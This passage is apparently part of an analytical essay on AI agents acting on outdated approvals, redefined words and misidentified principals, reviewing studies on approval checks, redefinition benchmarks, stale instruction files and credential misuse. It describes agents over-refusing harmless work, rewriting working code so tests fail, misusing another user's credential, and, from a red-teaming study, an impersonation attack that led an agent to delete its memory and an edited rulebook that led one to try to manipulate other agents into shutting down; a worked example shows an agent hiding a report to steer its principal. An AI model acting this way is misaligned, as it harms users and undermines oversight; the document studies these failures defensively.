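The word "one" matters because parts of two bad justifications can together look like a good one. Suppose the manager approves erasing disk A on Monday, when it holds only temporary files. On Tuesday somebody adds the payroll. The manager is told that the payroll has a backup, so she approves erasing the disk with the payroll on it. She then hears that the backup has failed and withdraws this second approval, but she forgets about Monday's, which is still live. A service that checks each part separately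 finds a live approval (Monday's) and an approval that matches the current contents (Tuesday's), so it erases the payroll even though no live approval covers doing so.

In symbols, let *J* stand for a justification and *p* for a required part. The careless service checks that

∀*p* ∃*J* (*J* supplies a valid *p*),

so that every part is valid in some justification or other. Santos-Grueiro's rule requires

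∃*J* ∀*p* (*J* supplies a valid *p*),

so that a single justification has every part. Each piece of evidence has to name the approval it belongs to, or the service couldn't tell the two conditions apart. Santos-Grueiro proved in Lean, with a computer checking each step, that a service following the rule never acts without a complete justification, provided that every change goes through the service and that it checks and acts in one indivisible step. None of the 17 advisories involved mixed evidence of this kind, though, so it may be rare in practice.

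The rule also lets the agent go ahead with an action when one approval has lapsed but a second, complete approval still covers the same effect.

The service has to compare the effects of a call rather than its wording. The repository request that reached release 1.3 was identical to the one the user had approved, so a check on its text would have passed. A service would have caught the change only if the approval had specified a private repository.

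In Santos-Grueiro's tests, services that followed the rule made no unauthorised changes, and the extra processing took less than a millisecond on average. In one exercise, agents had to fix a bug and publish the code, but lost permission to publish partway through without being told. Without a check on the approval, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to the live site in all 12 of their runs. With the check they never did, and in 11 of the 12 runs they published to a test site after being refused, as their instructions told them to if they lost permission. None of these agents used the status command in its instructions before first trying to publish.

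When the approval and the thing it concerns belong to different services, the approval service issues a reservation that the other service can use once before it expires. If the owner then withdraws approval, the action can still go ahead until the reservation expires. With a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, an approval could be up to 1.002 seconds out of date. A shorter reservation reduces that maximum, but more legitimate actions will then arrive after it expires.

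The larger difficulty is specifying which facts an approval depends on. If the manager approves erasing "scratch" and nobody has recorded that the disk must hold only temporary files, the service can check everything on its list and still destroy the customer records.

### Stopping when nothing is wrong

Listing too many facts causes the opposite error. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, each approval was tied to the version of the whole ticket, so a change to a field the agent had never read voided the approval. Each model lost three or four approvals this way. In another test, all five models sent two changes to the same ticket together, under approvals given for version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the protected service refused the second. The refusal followed the policy exactly, but both changes had been approved, and a reviewer who had seen them side by side would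 probably have expected the second to follow the first.

Agents can be overcautious too. In a further experiment, the system checked whether the authority for an action was still valid, and each model then made a single decision to commit the action or abort it. Each of the 54 tasks ran once with nothing wrong and four times with a fault, such as an expired approval or a changed target. The system flagged the fault in 215 of the 216 faulty runs.

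| Model | Flagged actions committed | Harmless actions committed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 of 215 | 0 of 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 215 | 22 of 54 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 8 of 128 | 26 of 33 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 215 | 25 of 54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 207 of 215 | 54 of 54 |

Qwen largely ignored the flags. GPT almost never committed a flagged action, but it aborted all 54 harmless ones as well, so a user would have got nothing done. (Fable's totals again leave out runs that its provider refused.)

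GPT aborted because it needed to check again, which the experiment didn't allow. In the study with the services, where agents could use their tools, GPT finished the task in all 72 runs in which nothing had changed. Its caution also made it the best at asking in that study, though it had made GPT useless when rechecking was impossible. A developer who wants an agent to be careful about stale approvals therefore has to give it a way to refresh them, because otherwise the agent can only refuse or risk acting on an outdated approval.

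### The same contents from a different source

A good rule must also recognise changes that don't matter. *VirtualSet* (Zhang, 2026) studies approvals that depend on a database query, such as permission to approve every purchase order whose supplier has a rating of at least 70. Suppose a supplier's rating was 80 when the reviewer gave permission and has since risen to 90. Under one policy the approval remains valid because the supplier still qualifies, while a stricter policy cancels it because the rating has changed since the review. In one set of tests, the first policy let 156 actions go ahead and the stricter one only 96.

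Neither policy is right for everything. An auditor who has signed off a particular set of figures may need the stricter one. It would be impractical for the manager's disk, because programs create new temporary files all the time and each one would cancel her approval. She only needs to know that all the files on the disk are still temporary, even if they have changed since she approved.

Zhang also tested whether an approval stays valid when the database's structure changes. In one test with stock records, an approval survived an unrelated renaming. It also survived when an administrator renamed the column it relied on, as long as a trusted record connected the old name to the new one and the stock figures were the same. If a step was missing from that record, the approval lapsed. Of the 30 approvals in this test, 12 survived the changes.

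A separate test changed the source of the data behind approvals. For example, an approval might depend on a supplier's certificate, and an administrator might then point the database at a different set of certificate records with identical contents. The query still selected the same purchase orders, but Zhang's system voided every approval that had relied on the old records. Approvals that had never used the certificates stayed valid, and in total 22 of 40 approvals did.

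The system made the expected decision in all 40 cases, but Zhang had written the rule for what counted as expected before scoring them. The result shows that software can apply the rule, but not whether an approval should lapse when its source changes but its contents don't.

One argument for voiding the approval is that two sources with the same contents may later differ. In another of Zhang's experiments, a current and a retired inventory began with the same 77 stock counts, and then each changed independently. Software that kept using the retired inventory made 24 mistakes in 54 cases. It allowed 12 actions it should have refused and refused 12 it should have allowed. This is a reason to read the right source from now on, but it isn't clearly a reason to cancel an approval when the right source still contains everything the reviewer relied on.

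A better argument is that where a text comes from can matter even when its contents are the same. A certificate in the issuing body's register is evidence that the supplier passed an inspection. The same words in a file the supplier maintains are much weaker evidence, so a reviewer who trusted the first might not trust the second. Software that compares only contents would miss a switch from the register to the supplier's file, just as software that compares only disk names would miss the move from disk A to disk B.

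However, most changes of source are probably routine, as when a company moves its records to a new system. If every such move voided existing approvals, people would get so many repeat requests that they would soon stop reading them. So Zhang's outcome seems right as a default when nobody has vouched for the new source, but too strict when somebody with authority over the records has. As the test with the renamed columns suggests, the person who moves the records could state that the new source replaces the old one, and the software could then keep the approval if the contents match.

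## How language models handle changed definitions

Telling an AI agent that a word has a new meaning helps only if its language model then uses that meaning. The model also needs the separate ability to notice that a word may have a special meaning when nobody has supplied the definition. Recent models are much better at using a stated definition than at noticing a missing one.

### Redefining pi

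A few years ago, language models were bad at handling changed definitions. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reported the results of a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Redefine, one of the 11 winning entries, gives a familiar symbol or word a new meaning and then tests the model with an easy question about it. For example, one prompt redefines π as 462, and the model has to choose whether the first digit of π is 4 or 3.

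People find this trivial. Contractors who checked a sample of the 1,244 questions agreed with the answer key every time. But in every model family, the largest model did worse than the smallest, and in more than half of the families it did no better than guessing.

McKenzie and colleagues suggested that a model draws on both its training text and its prompt, and that larger models rely more on what they learned in training. They worried that a model might keep giving an old fact after looking up a new one. Most of the models had been trained only to predict text, but performance also fell as size increased in the model families trained to follow instructions.

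Programming languages offer a stricter test because a redefinition in code has an exact effect. In Python, "len" returns an object's length and "print" displays output, but a programmer can swap the two names with one line. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) put a line of this kind before each of 1,000 real functions. They then compared the probabilities that models assigned to the original code, which was now wrong, and to a version with the names swapped to match.

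Every model preferred the wrong version every time. Larger models preferred it more strongly in two families of general text models, while models trained on code showed no clear improvement with size. Chat models did badly even when they saw both versions and had to pick the correct one. Anthropic's models were right 10% to 18% of the time and OpenAI's less than 4%. Random guessing would have scored 50%.

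### Following a stated definition today

The best models now do very well on the same Redefine questions. In November 2026, Wu and Xiao's *When Local Definitions Are Missing* reported that GPT-6-astra used the stated meaning 99.8% of the time (two or three wrong answers), GPT-5.6-terra 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 63.0% (about 460 wrong answers). When Wu and Xiao deleted the redefinitions, both GPT models went back to the usual meaning about 98% of the time, so they were responding to the redefinitions. However, the questions have been public since the contest, and newer models may have seen them in training.

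Harder questions give models more chances to make mistakes. In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) redefined 15 mathematical and physical constants and tested 19 models on them. Some new values were close to the real ones (π = 4.5), some were absurd (π = −10), and some were the values of other constants. The easiest questions required a first digit, the next level a simple calculation, and the hardest several steps of reasoning. The researchers counted an answer as "anchored" if the model had answered correctly before the redefinition but kept to the old value afterwards.

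On the hardest questions, which redefined one constant as a very different one, the smallest of three Llama models gave anchored answers to 3 of the 15 questions, the middle one to 5 and the largest to 8. The largest gave 14 anchored answers when it chose from a list. Asking models to reason step by step didn't reliably help, but showing them worked examples often did. Larger models were also less likely to refuse to answer. Refusals made up more than half of the smallest Llama's wrong answers and about 1% of the largest's.

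Some of these anchored answers may have been right. One of the hardest questions redefines π and then asks for the Earth's surface area, but calling −10 "π" doesn't change the size of the Earth. A model that gives the real area may have understood the redefinition, even though the answer key counts its answer as wrong. On the two easier levels, where the answer usually does depend on the new value, the largest Llama gave no anchored answers to free-response questions with absurd values, though it gave some when constants swapped values. The study shows that a familiar value can interfere with applying a new one, but its most striking figures come from the questions where the correct answer is least clear.

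*When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) redefined the operators of digital logic, such as "and" and "or", and found that three leading models kept reverting to the standard meanings. When a prompt left out important hardware details, the models assumed them instead of asking. A score of 99.8% on questions about the first digit of π therefore doesn't guarantee the same reliability on a long technical task.

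### When nobody supplies the definition

Most of Wu and Xiao's study concerns definitions that exist but are missing from the prompt. In one example, a distribution agreement defines "Trademarks" as the names listed in Exhibit A, and a later clause tells the distributor to report any unauthorised use of the Trademarks. The contract therefore doesn't require the distributor to report a confusingly similar name that isn't in the exhibit. GPT-5.6-terra got this wrong when it saw only the later clause, but answered correctly when it also saw the definition.

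In practice, a model can easily miss the definition it needs, because software often gives it only the few passages of a long document that seem most relevant. When Wu and Xiao tried this with contracts, the passages included the necessary definition only 29% to 44% of the time.

The multiple-choice questions were based on four sources: commercial contracts, the glossaries of 35 Reddit communities, the documentation of a cryptocurrency exchange, and an invented vocabulary for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Each question had four options, and the correct answer depended on how the source used a term. Models answered with and without a definition of the term.

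The invented vocabulary gives the clearest comparison, because Wu and Xiao chose in advance which words would have special meanings. This table shows how often two models were wrong without the definitions.

| Kind of word | GPT-6-astra | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 36.5% | 44.2% |
| Invented word | 12.7% | 25.3% |
| Common word in its usual meaning | 4.2% | 14.8% |

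Redefined familiar words may cause a model more trouble than invented ones. An invented word has no usual meaning to mislead the model, and its strangeness may prompt a closer look at the context. Nothing about a familiar word shows that its meaning has changed, which was also true of the name "scratch" on Wednesday night.

### Repeated answers and confidence

If a model's answers to questions containing these words varied between attempts, software could check for that variation and supply definitions only where necessary. Wu and Xiao tested this by having DeepSeek V4 Flash answer each of 761 questions from the invented vocabulary once, then ten more times with some randomness. Its first answer was wrong on 229 questions. On 93 of those, it gave the same wrong answer all ten times. Taking the most common of the ten answers still left 142 wrong.

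They also measured whether the model was less confident when it was wrong. If we pick one wrong answer and one right answer at random, a useless measure of confidence would be lower for the wrong one half the time. For common words with new meanings, the model's stated confidence was lower for the wrong answer 46% of the time, no better than chance. Agreement among its ten answers was lower for the wrong answer 56% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

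A model's confidence was more informative when it had a definition. Jev, a model designed to report how sure it is, gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 64% of the time without definitions and 82% of the time with them. Software that uses confidence to detect a missing definition would therefore be relying on it when it is least informative. Wu and Xiao caution that Jev also made different mistakes once it had the definitions, so its ability to judge its own reliability may not have improved.

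More reasoning doesn't necessarily help a model notice a gap in a definition either. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models could detect falsified definitions, such as ones with a part removed. All the models missed the same 69. In another 78 cases, both models that reasoned before answering accepted a false definition that at least one of the other models rejected. Sometimes a reasoning model filled in the missing part itself, or mentioned the problem and then accepted the definition anyway.

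### What supplying the definition repairs

For the invented vocabulary, the original definitions raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy from 69.9% to 96.6%, correcting 209 answers and making 6 correct ones wrong. When the model wrote its own explanation of each term from general knowledge, its accuracy rose only to 70.8%, because the explanations corrected 86 answers and made 79 correct ones wrong. This is expected, since a model that doesn't know the office's meaning of a word can't recover it by explaining the usual meaning.

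Some of the improvement may have come from the model matching words in the definition to words in the right option. Wu and Xiao therefore looked separately at 180 questions where a simple check found no such clue. On these questions, the original definitions still raised accuracy from 61.7% to 91.1%, and the model's own explanations lowered it to 54.4%.

Real contracts were harder. On 1,500 contract questions, chosen to include many difficult ones, the definitions raised GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy only from 78.7% to 84.0%. They corrected 163 of its 320 wrong answers but turned 83 right answers into wrong ones. A contract's definition may refer to another clause or an exhibit, so it isn't always enough by itself. In a separate set of 671 questions about contract terms, the original wording raised accuracy from 77.2% to 98.2%. The difference suggests that the benefit depends heavily on how the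 question relates to the definition.

Some of the answer keys were also wrong. A language model drafted them, and nobody has checked most of them. One of the two researchers reviewed 27 questions and found that the source supported the key in 10 cases, failed to support it or made the question invalid in 14, and was borderline in 3. These proportions may not hold for all the keys, because 17 of the 27 were questions on which two other models had disagreed during an earlier check. The contract figures deserve more caution than those for the invented vocabulary, where GPT-6-astra's overall error rate fell from 18.2% to 1.8% once it had an explanation drawn from the source. An error rate that low would be unlikely if many of the vocabulary keys were wrong.

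The larger limitation is that the models had to choose an answer and couldn't ask what a word meant or search the rest of the document. Wu and Xiao's results therefore show that models often fail to detect when they are missing a definition, but not how often an agent with access to the full contract would look it up.

### How later sentences affect a definition

Even a definition in the prompt can lose its effect if people then use the word differently. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) studied this in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, using 30 English words, which make 870 ordered pairs. They told a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to interpret one word as another, then had it finish a sentence.

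A model might learn that "letter" means mouse and then have to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray ...". Across all the pairs, such a redefinition raised the average probability of the newly assigned word (here "letter") from 0% to 59%, while the probability of the ordinary word ("mouse") fell from 18% to 2%.

Goworek and Dubossarsky then added a sentence between the redefinition and the sentence to complete. This had little effect when there was no redefinition, but when there was one, the effect depended on how the words were used in the added sentence.

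| Redefinition | Sentence in between | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "letter" means mouse | The letter eats crumbs. | almost none |
| "letter" means mouse | The mouse eats crumbs. | the model goes back to "mouse" for the animal |
| "mouse" means letter | The letter eats crumbs. | the model goes back to "letter" for the thing in an envelope |
| "mouse" means letter | The mouse eats crumbs. | the redefinition weakens but still prevails |

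The model's behaviour may not be a mistake. If someone announces that "letter" means mouse and then calls a mouse a "mouse", a listener has some reason to doubt that the announcement was serious.

It is also unclear what the model should have done. The instruction was about how to interpret "letter", but the test measured which word the model produced. A person could agree to read "letter" as mouse and still write "mouse". Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge this. They also tested only one model, without letting it reason before it answered. Still, the result suggests a risk for long conversations. A manager might tell her agent that "scratch" now means disk B, then paste in an old report that uses "scratch" for disk A. She would intend the report as background, but the agent could treat it as evidence of what she means by "scratch".

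### Instruction files that no longer match the code

Coding agents usually read an instruction file before starting work on a project. The file lists the team's conventions, such as "Use print() for progress messages". If the team later switches from print() to logging and forgets to update the file, the agent has an instruction that conflicts with the code.

For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (October 2026), Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which the instruction file asked for one set of conventions and the working code used another. In some projects the file asked for print and the code used logging, and in others this was reversed, so that a model's own preferences wouldn't decide the result. Two agents, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI running GPT-6 Sol, then added a feature to each project.

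The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices and the existing code in 4.2%, and the rest matched neither. Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs, but 86% of its choices in those runs still followed the file. Codex CLI reported the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs it rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

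Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's instruction file, telling the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to report the inconsistencies. Agreement with the code rose by 87.2 percentage points to 91.4%. Neither agent rewrote existing code any more, and every run passed its tests.

Xu and Wu attribute the original behaviour to agents receiving the instruction file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give instructions priority over tool output, so that an attacker can't take control of an agent by hiding commands in a web page. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. A more direct test would deliver the same file as tool output and see whether the agents stopped following it. If Xu and Wu are right, the training has an unfortunate side effect, because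 agents that correctly refuse to take orders from a file they open also fail to use it as evidence about whether their own orders are out of date.

The added sentence made the agents follow a different rule, which worked so well partly because it was right for all 40 projects. Suppose a team has just decided to switch from print to logging and has updated the instruction file but not yet the code. The file and the code would disagree as before, but now the file would be correct. With the added sentence, the agent would probably keep using print. To tell these situations apart, it would need to know which source changed last and why, perhaps from the project's history. The request to report inconsistencies is therefore useful even when the rest of the sentence gives the wrong answer, because someone who knows the team's plans can then correct the agent.

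### Changes that never reach the prompt

These experiments all measure how models respond to words in a prompt. If the manager writes, "From now on, scratch means disk B," a leading model will probably do as she says. If the office has a glossary that defines "scratch" but nobody gives it to the agent, the agent is in a position more like that of GPT-6-astra trying to answer questions without the definitions. Wednesday's renaming is a different problem because it may not appear in any message or document. A model could follow every stated definition and still erase the customer records. This fits Santos-Grueiro's finding that the strongest models mostly stopped when notified of a change but often went ahead when they weren't.

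Asking the model what it thinks "scratch" means could even make matters worse. Programmers commonly use the word for temporary storage, so the model would probably explain that a scratch disk holds files nobody needs, which would sound like a good reason to erase disk B.

Models can also have outdated definitions from training, because they learn a word's usual meaning from text written before their training ended. For GPT-6-astra, that was April 30, 2026, according to OpenAI. An insurer might adopt the new definition of obesity in its handbook and then tell an agent to invite "every adult with obesity" for a check-up. Without the handbook, the agent might well use body mass index alone, because most writing about obesity does. Giving the agent the insurer's definition should largely solve this, but only while somebody keeps the agent's copy up to date. If the insurer changes its criteria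 again and nobody replaces the copy, Xu and Wu's results suggest that the agent will keep following the old criteria, even if it detects a conflict with the insurer's newer records.

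## When the agent's own principal is the thing redefined

An agent that obeys the manager's order about "scratch" is also following the more general rule "do what your principal tells you." "Your principal" is a referring expression too, and if it comes to refer to the wrong person, the agent may erase the wrong disk tonight and then obey every other order that person gives.

### A person, a role or a procedure

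Suppose the manager is called Ortiz. Her company could tell the agent to obey Ortiz by name, to obey whoever is operations manager, or to obey whoever a stated procedure recognises, such as the person named in the latest register entry signed by two directors. Ortiz's name is rigid, while the role and the procedure are descriptive. With a role, the agent has to judge who holds it. A procedure gives the agent a test to apply instead, but the test can give the wrong answer.

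| Situation | Obey Ortiz | Obey the operations manager | Obey whoever the signed register names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel lawfully takes over Ortiz's job | keeps obeying Ortiz | obeys Patel | obeys Patel once two directors have signed |
| An impostor gives orders | refuses, if it can recognise Ortiz | refuses, if it can tell who has the job | refuses, unless the impostor can forge an entry |
| A thief copies the agent and runs it elsewhere | refuses the thief | refuses, unless "manager" means whoever runs the agent | refuses, unless the thief can replace the register |
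| Ortiz wants different things on Monday and Thursday | no answer | no answer | an answer only if the procedure includes a rule for this |

Identifying the principal by name works badly when somebody else lawfully takes over. If Ortiz left for a competitor, the agent would still take her orders. She could tell it to obey Patel before she goes, but not if she dies or leaves after a quarrel.

An impostor creates a different kind of problem, because none of the three rules specifies how to recognise the person it refers to. "Obey Ortiz" is clear about whom to obey, but the agent can't see Ortiz. It sees an account name, a password or a style of writing, and somebody else may be able to supply any of these. Making the evidence part of the rule, as in "obey whoever gives the right password", doesn't solve the problem, because someone who steals the password is then the person the rule refers to,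 and the agent has no reason to object.

Theft of the whole system is even harder to deal with, because the thief may control the agent's memory, its clock and its copy of the register. The company could make directors sign entries with secret cryptographic keys that the thief doesn't have. That would stop the thief from forging a signature, but not from changing the part of the agent that checks signatures. The agent's best hope is to notice that something is wrong before the thief makes that change, and stop acting.

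### An owner's name and an edited rulebook

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of AI agents. The agents had email accounts, their own computers and access to the chat service Discord. Each had an owner, the person who had set it up and controlled it.

One researcher changed their Discord display name to that of an agent's owner and asked for things only the owner could order. The agent refused because it could see that the account's permanent Discord identifier wasn't the owner's. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same display name. The agent had no record of the earlier conversation there, and it accepted the name and a confident tone as proof of identity. It deleted its stored memory and instructions when told to, and the researcher was able to reassign administrative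 access.

This defeats the rule that names a particular person, at least when the agent recognises that person by a label anybody can adopt. The agent's instructions were about one man, but in the new channel it obeyed whoever was using his name. A rule based on a role would also do badly here, because if the agent's principal were "whoever has administrative access", the researcher could have become its rightful principal by tricking it once.

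Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent identifier into the agent's instructions, so that the agent can check it in every channel. This should stop the same trick on Discord, but it wouldn't help on a service without permanent identifiers, or against somebody who had taken over the owner's account. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, so a few failed attacks would have been poor evidence that the agent was safe.

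Another researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for running its chat server. The agent saved in its memory a link to the document, which the researcher could still edit. The researcher later added "holidays" with special rules, and when reminded to check the date, the agent tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. The researcher also added a list of banned members, and the agent removed people from the server when asked to enforce the bans. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked.

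The agent was following a procedure, but the attack succeeded because "the constitution" meant whatever text was at a certain address. Checking the text against a stored hash would have caught the edits, but the agent would still have been following rules that an outsider had helped to write. It needed to know whether its owner had approved the document and each later change.

These are single cases from an exploratory study, so they show that such failures can happen but not how often. Shapira and colleagues attribute the failures partly to agents lacking what they call a stakeholder model, an account of whom the agent serves, who else its actions affect and what it owes to each. They found that agents without one tend to satisfy whoever speaks most urgently, recently or forcefully.

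### Writing the owner next to the credential

Sometimes an agent knows whom it is working for and still uses somebody else's authority. A company assistant might save Alice's password while working for her and later find it in its notes while working for Bob. The password would still get it into Alice's account, even though the request came from Bob.

So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, studied this by simulating 99 users with accounts on shopping, email and payment apps. They first pooled all the users' logins in one memory. Searches of that memory returned another user's credential for 84.7% of the apps a task required, but agents seldom used it. DeepSeek's model used another user's credential in none of 60 runs when the notes in memory described earlier sessions, and in three of 60 when they presented the logins as facts about the current user.

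To make the mistake easier, the researchers then replaced the user's own credential for one app in the notes with another user's working credential. When the notes presented it as an ordinary saved login, without naming an owner, each of the seven models used it in 28 to 33 of 35 runs. The other user's account changed in 4 to 15 of those runs. In one run, the agent bought the right earbuds with another user's saved card and received full marks on the task's official tests.

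Naming the owner removed most of this misuse. In the clearest comparison, the notes were identical except that one version began with "Earlier session for" and the owner's name. Across both sets of tasks, agents misused the credential in 92 of 305 runs without the name and in 1 of 305 with it. On the second set, misuse fell from 20 of 35 runs to 1 for Claude Sonnet 5, from 18 to 0 for gpt-oss-120b, from 12 to 0 for GPT-5.4 and from 9 to 0 for DeepSeek. The other three models rarely used the credential with either version.

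When the usernames were phone numbers, DeepSeek and Sonnet each misused the credential in 17 of 35 runs without the owner's name and in none with it, so the agents weren't just matching the name to a similar username. The position or wording of the name mattered, since a tag at the end of the line ("account owner: ...") reduced Sonnet's misuse only from 31 runs to 28. A general instruction to use a credential only if it belonged to the requester reduced it to 25.

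But the agents accepted whatever owner the notes named. When So and colleagues falsely put the requester's name on every line, DeepSeek used the other person's credential in 13 of 35 runs and Sonnet in 19. When the name was in a field at the start of each line, DeepSeek did so in 32 runs and Sonnet in 30, about as many as when the notes named no owner. The software that writes the note should therefore take the name from the owner's login session, not from a claim made by a user or found in a document.

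When the memory held only the user's own credentials, each model completed three to five fewer tasks with the safer notes. The experiment also exaggerates the danger because, by design, the only credential available to the agent was the wrong one. When the notes also included the user's own credential, misuse fell from 31 runs to 1 for DeepSeek and from 31 to 0 for Sonnet. A company should in any case keep its users' passwords apart and treat the owner's name as a second safeguard.

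### An agent that aims only to be correctable

If agents so easily lose track of whom they serve, designers could make serving the right person an agent's central purpose. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes making it the only purpose, by giving an agent no goal except to empower its principal to correct it. Designers have usually thought of giving an AI a useful goal, such as curing cancer, and adding a willingness to accept correction. Harms expects the useful goal to work against the correction, as it did for the agent that locked the list of disk names.

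*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes how researchers might train and test such a system. It would protect itself only because it was its principal's tool, and would shut down at once when told to. It would still do useful work, because following orders is part of leaving the principal in control. One of the paper's training examples concerns an agent that finds a refrigerator door open. The principal may have wanted it open, but she can easily reopen it and can't reverse the spoiling of the food, so the agent closes the door and tells her. By the same reasoning, the agent would leave disk B alone on Wednesday night to protect the customer records. If that turns out to be wrong, Ortiz can have the disk erased on Thursday.

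The proposal assumes somebody has already settled who the principal is. Potham and Harms write of "designated" human principals, and in an *AI corrigibility debate* Harms described the principal as a person or group that "we've also identified" as in charge. They list several places where a system could keep its understanding of the principal, including the conversation, its standing instructions, an outside memory and the model's own weights (the numbers that training adjusts). They plan to compare how well each resists manipulation. An outside memory is easy to update when Patel takes over, but *Agents of Chaos* shows how easily an outsider can exploit one. Weights are harder to tamper with, but also harder to change after a lawful succession. Systems with several principals are a matter for later research.

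A mistake about the principal would matter more for this agent than for most, because it has no other values that might make it refuse. In another training example, a principal orders a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and Potham and Harms label the agent's refusal as wrong for a purely corrigible agent. But they also want separate technical limits on what any principal can order, and certification for the people who become principals. So under their proposal, much of the safety problem becomes choosing the right principal and securing that choice.

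### Today's principal and tomorrow's

Even with Ortiz securely in charge, "what Ortiz wants" may refer to different things on different days. Suppose that on Monday she orders the agent to erase the scratch disk every night for a week. On Thursday morning she is due to see a report, which has an even chance of persuading her to have the files sorted and archived instead. That is a harder job, and the agent succeeds at it only half the time. Hiding the report would reduce the chance that she changes her mind to 10%. If each successful night is worth 1, the week is worth:

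| How the agent scores each night | Show her the report | Hide it |
|---|---|---|
| By what she wanted on Monday | 3 + 4 × 0.5 = 5 | 3 + 4 × 0.9 = 6.6 |
| By what she wants that night | 3 + 4 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 6 | 3 + 4 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 6.8 |

An agent loyal to what its principal wanted on Monday hides the report to keep those wishes from changing. An agent that follows her current wishes also hides it, because it scores better if she keeps wanting the easier thing. Both agents manipulate her, and they can do so while knowing who she is and still learning from her, unlike in fully updated deference, where the agent has stopped learning.

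Harms can answer this version of the objection. His agent tries to keep Ortiz able to correct it, rather than to satisfy her wishes, and hiding the report makes her less able to correct it on Thursday.

The same problem arises when we ask which day's Ortiz the agent should empower. On Monday she might say, "Keep erasing it all week, whatever I tell you later." If she tells it to stop on Thursday, obeying her takes away the power she had on Monday, but ignoring her takes away the power she has now. An agent that gave every day equal weight could even refuse to shut down today so that it would be available to her next month. Harms recognised this problem and suggested giving most weight to the present. He has since withdrawn the mathematical definition he was using, after finding that an agent maximising it could have a reason to ruin the world.

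*Why should corrigible agents favor the present* takes up the question he left open, which is why the latest command should win, as it apparently should. One good reason is that people can correct a mistake only after it has happened. Monday's Ortiz gave her order without knowing what the agent would do, and she can't come back to change her mind. Thursday's Ortiz can see what it did from Monday to Wednesday, and can reinstate Monday's order if she still likes it.

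This supports a default, with exceptions for people who know they will be drunk or under threat later and arrange in advance for the agent to ignore them. But the default doesn't fully protect tomorrow's principal. If Ortiz asks today for help making sure she never wants to cancel the job, an agent that favours the present has some reason to help. Harms would have the agent avoid changing her values. But teaching her philosophy might change them too, and he admits he has no good way to separate welcome influence from unwelcome.

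### Anthropic's official processes

Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, whether somebody counts as a user or as a business building on Claude depends on their role in the conversation, not on who they are. When these principals and Anthropic disagree about safety, the company's official decision-making processes have the final say. The constitution gives as its reason that current laws and norms make the company responsible for Claude, and that an AI which chose its own overseer would be dangerous. It doesn't base this on any special wisdom at Anthropic.

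So the final authority is Anthropic's official processes, not a particular person or even everybody who works there. An executive who secretly retrained Claude for private purposes would be acting outside those processes. If Claude has strong evidence of something like that, or that somebody has stolen its weights, it should stop helping and become safely passive. It should do the same if Anthropic engages in extreme misconduct through its official processes. Even then, Claude shouldn't deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist shutdown or retraining.

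This does well on three of the four tests. A new chief executive inherits authority through the company's processes, but a thief doesn't. Claude should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. When the processes reach a different decision from last year's, the new decision presumably counts.

One objection is that people can redefine a procedure as well. Suppose Anthropic's board lawfully gave one person the power to make every decision about Claude. "Anthropic's official processes" would still refer to something, but the checks that made it reasonable to defer to them would be gone. Defining the phrase as the processes in place on a certain date, plus any changes made through those processes, would exclude a forged change but not this one, because the board followed its own rules.

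Anthropic expects to revise the constitution too. A commentary in Lawfare leaves open whether outside examiners will have real authority to amend it. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany finds it unclear how the company's more specific guidelines rank against one another, and notes that the text avoids possible conflicts between loyalty to Anthropic and Claude's other commitments. One advantage the constitution has over the rulebook in *Agents of Chaos* is that Claude learns it in training instead of following a link, so an outsider would need control of the training to change what Claude learned. But anyone with that control could also change what Claude understood by "official processes", and the retrained model might have no memory of the old meaning to compare with the new one.

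The constitution's main answer to a lawful change for the worse is the exception for extreme misconduct, which requires Claude to judge what the processes are doing, whoever approved them. This reintroduces the risk of an AI deciding for itself whom to obey, but the risk is limited because the judgement only allows Claude to stop helping. If Claude wrongly concludes that Anthropic has gone bad, people lose its help but can still retrain it. Losing that help could be serious if they were relying on it in an emergency, but it is much safer than letting Claude choose a new principal.

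It also means anyone who can fake the evidence can stop the agent from helping. Shapira and colleagues tested something similar by emailing two agents from a stranger's address. The sender claimed to be their real owner and said a thief now controlled the owner's email and Discord accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the story. But they checked it by messaging the Discord account to ask whether their owner still controlled it, and a thief would also have said yes.

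## Choosing between the old referent, the new one and asking

An agent can be certain that Ortiz is its principal and still not know which disk she wants erased. It needs a rule for when a name has come to refer to something else. In the five rules below, the old referent is what the words referred to when the principal last gave or confirmed the instruction, and the new referent is what they refer to when the agent acts.

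- **Keep:** act on the old referent, and do nothing if it no longer exists.
- **Follow:** act on the new referent.
- **Overlap:** act only on what the old and new referents have in common.
- **Purpose:** work out what the principal wanted the instruction to achieve, and act on whatever now achieves it.
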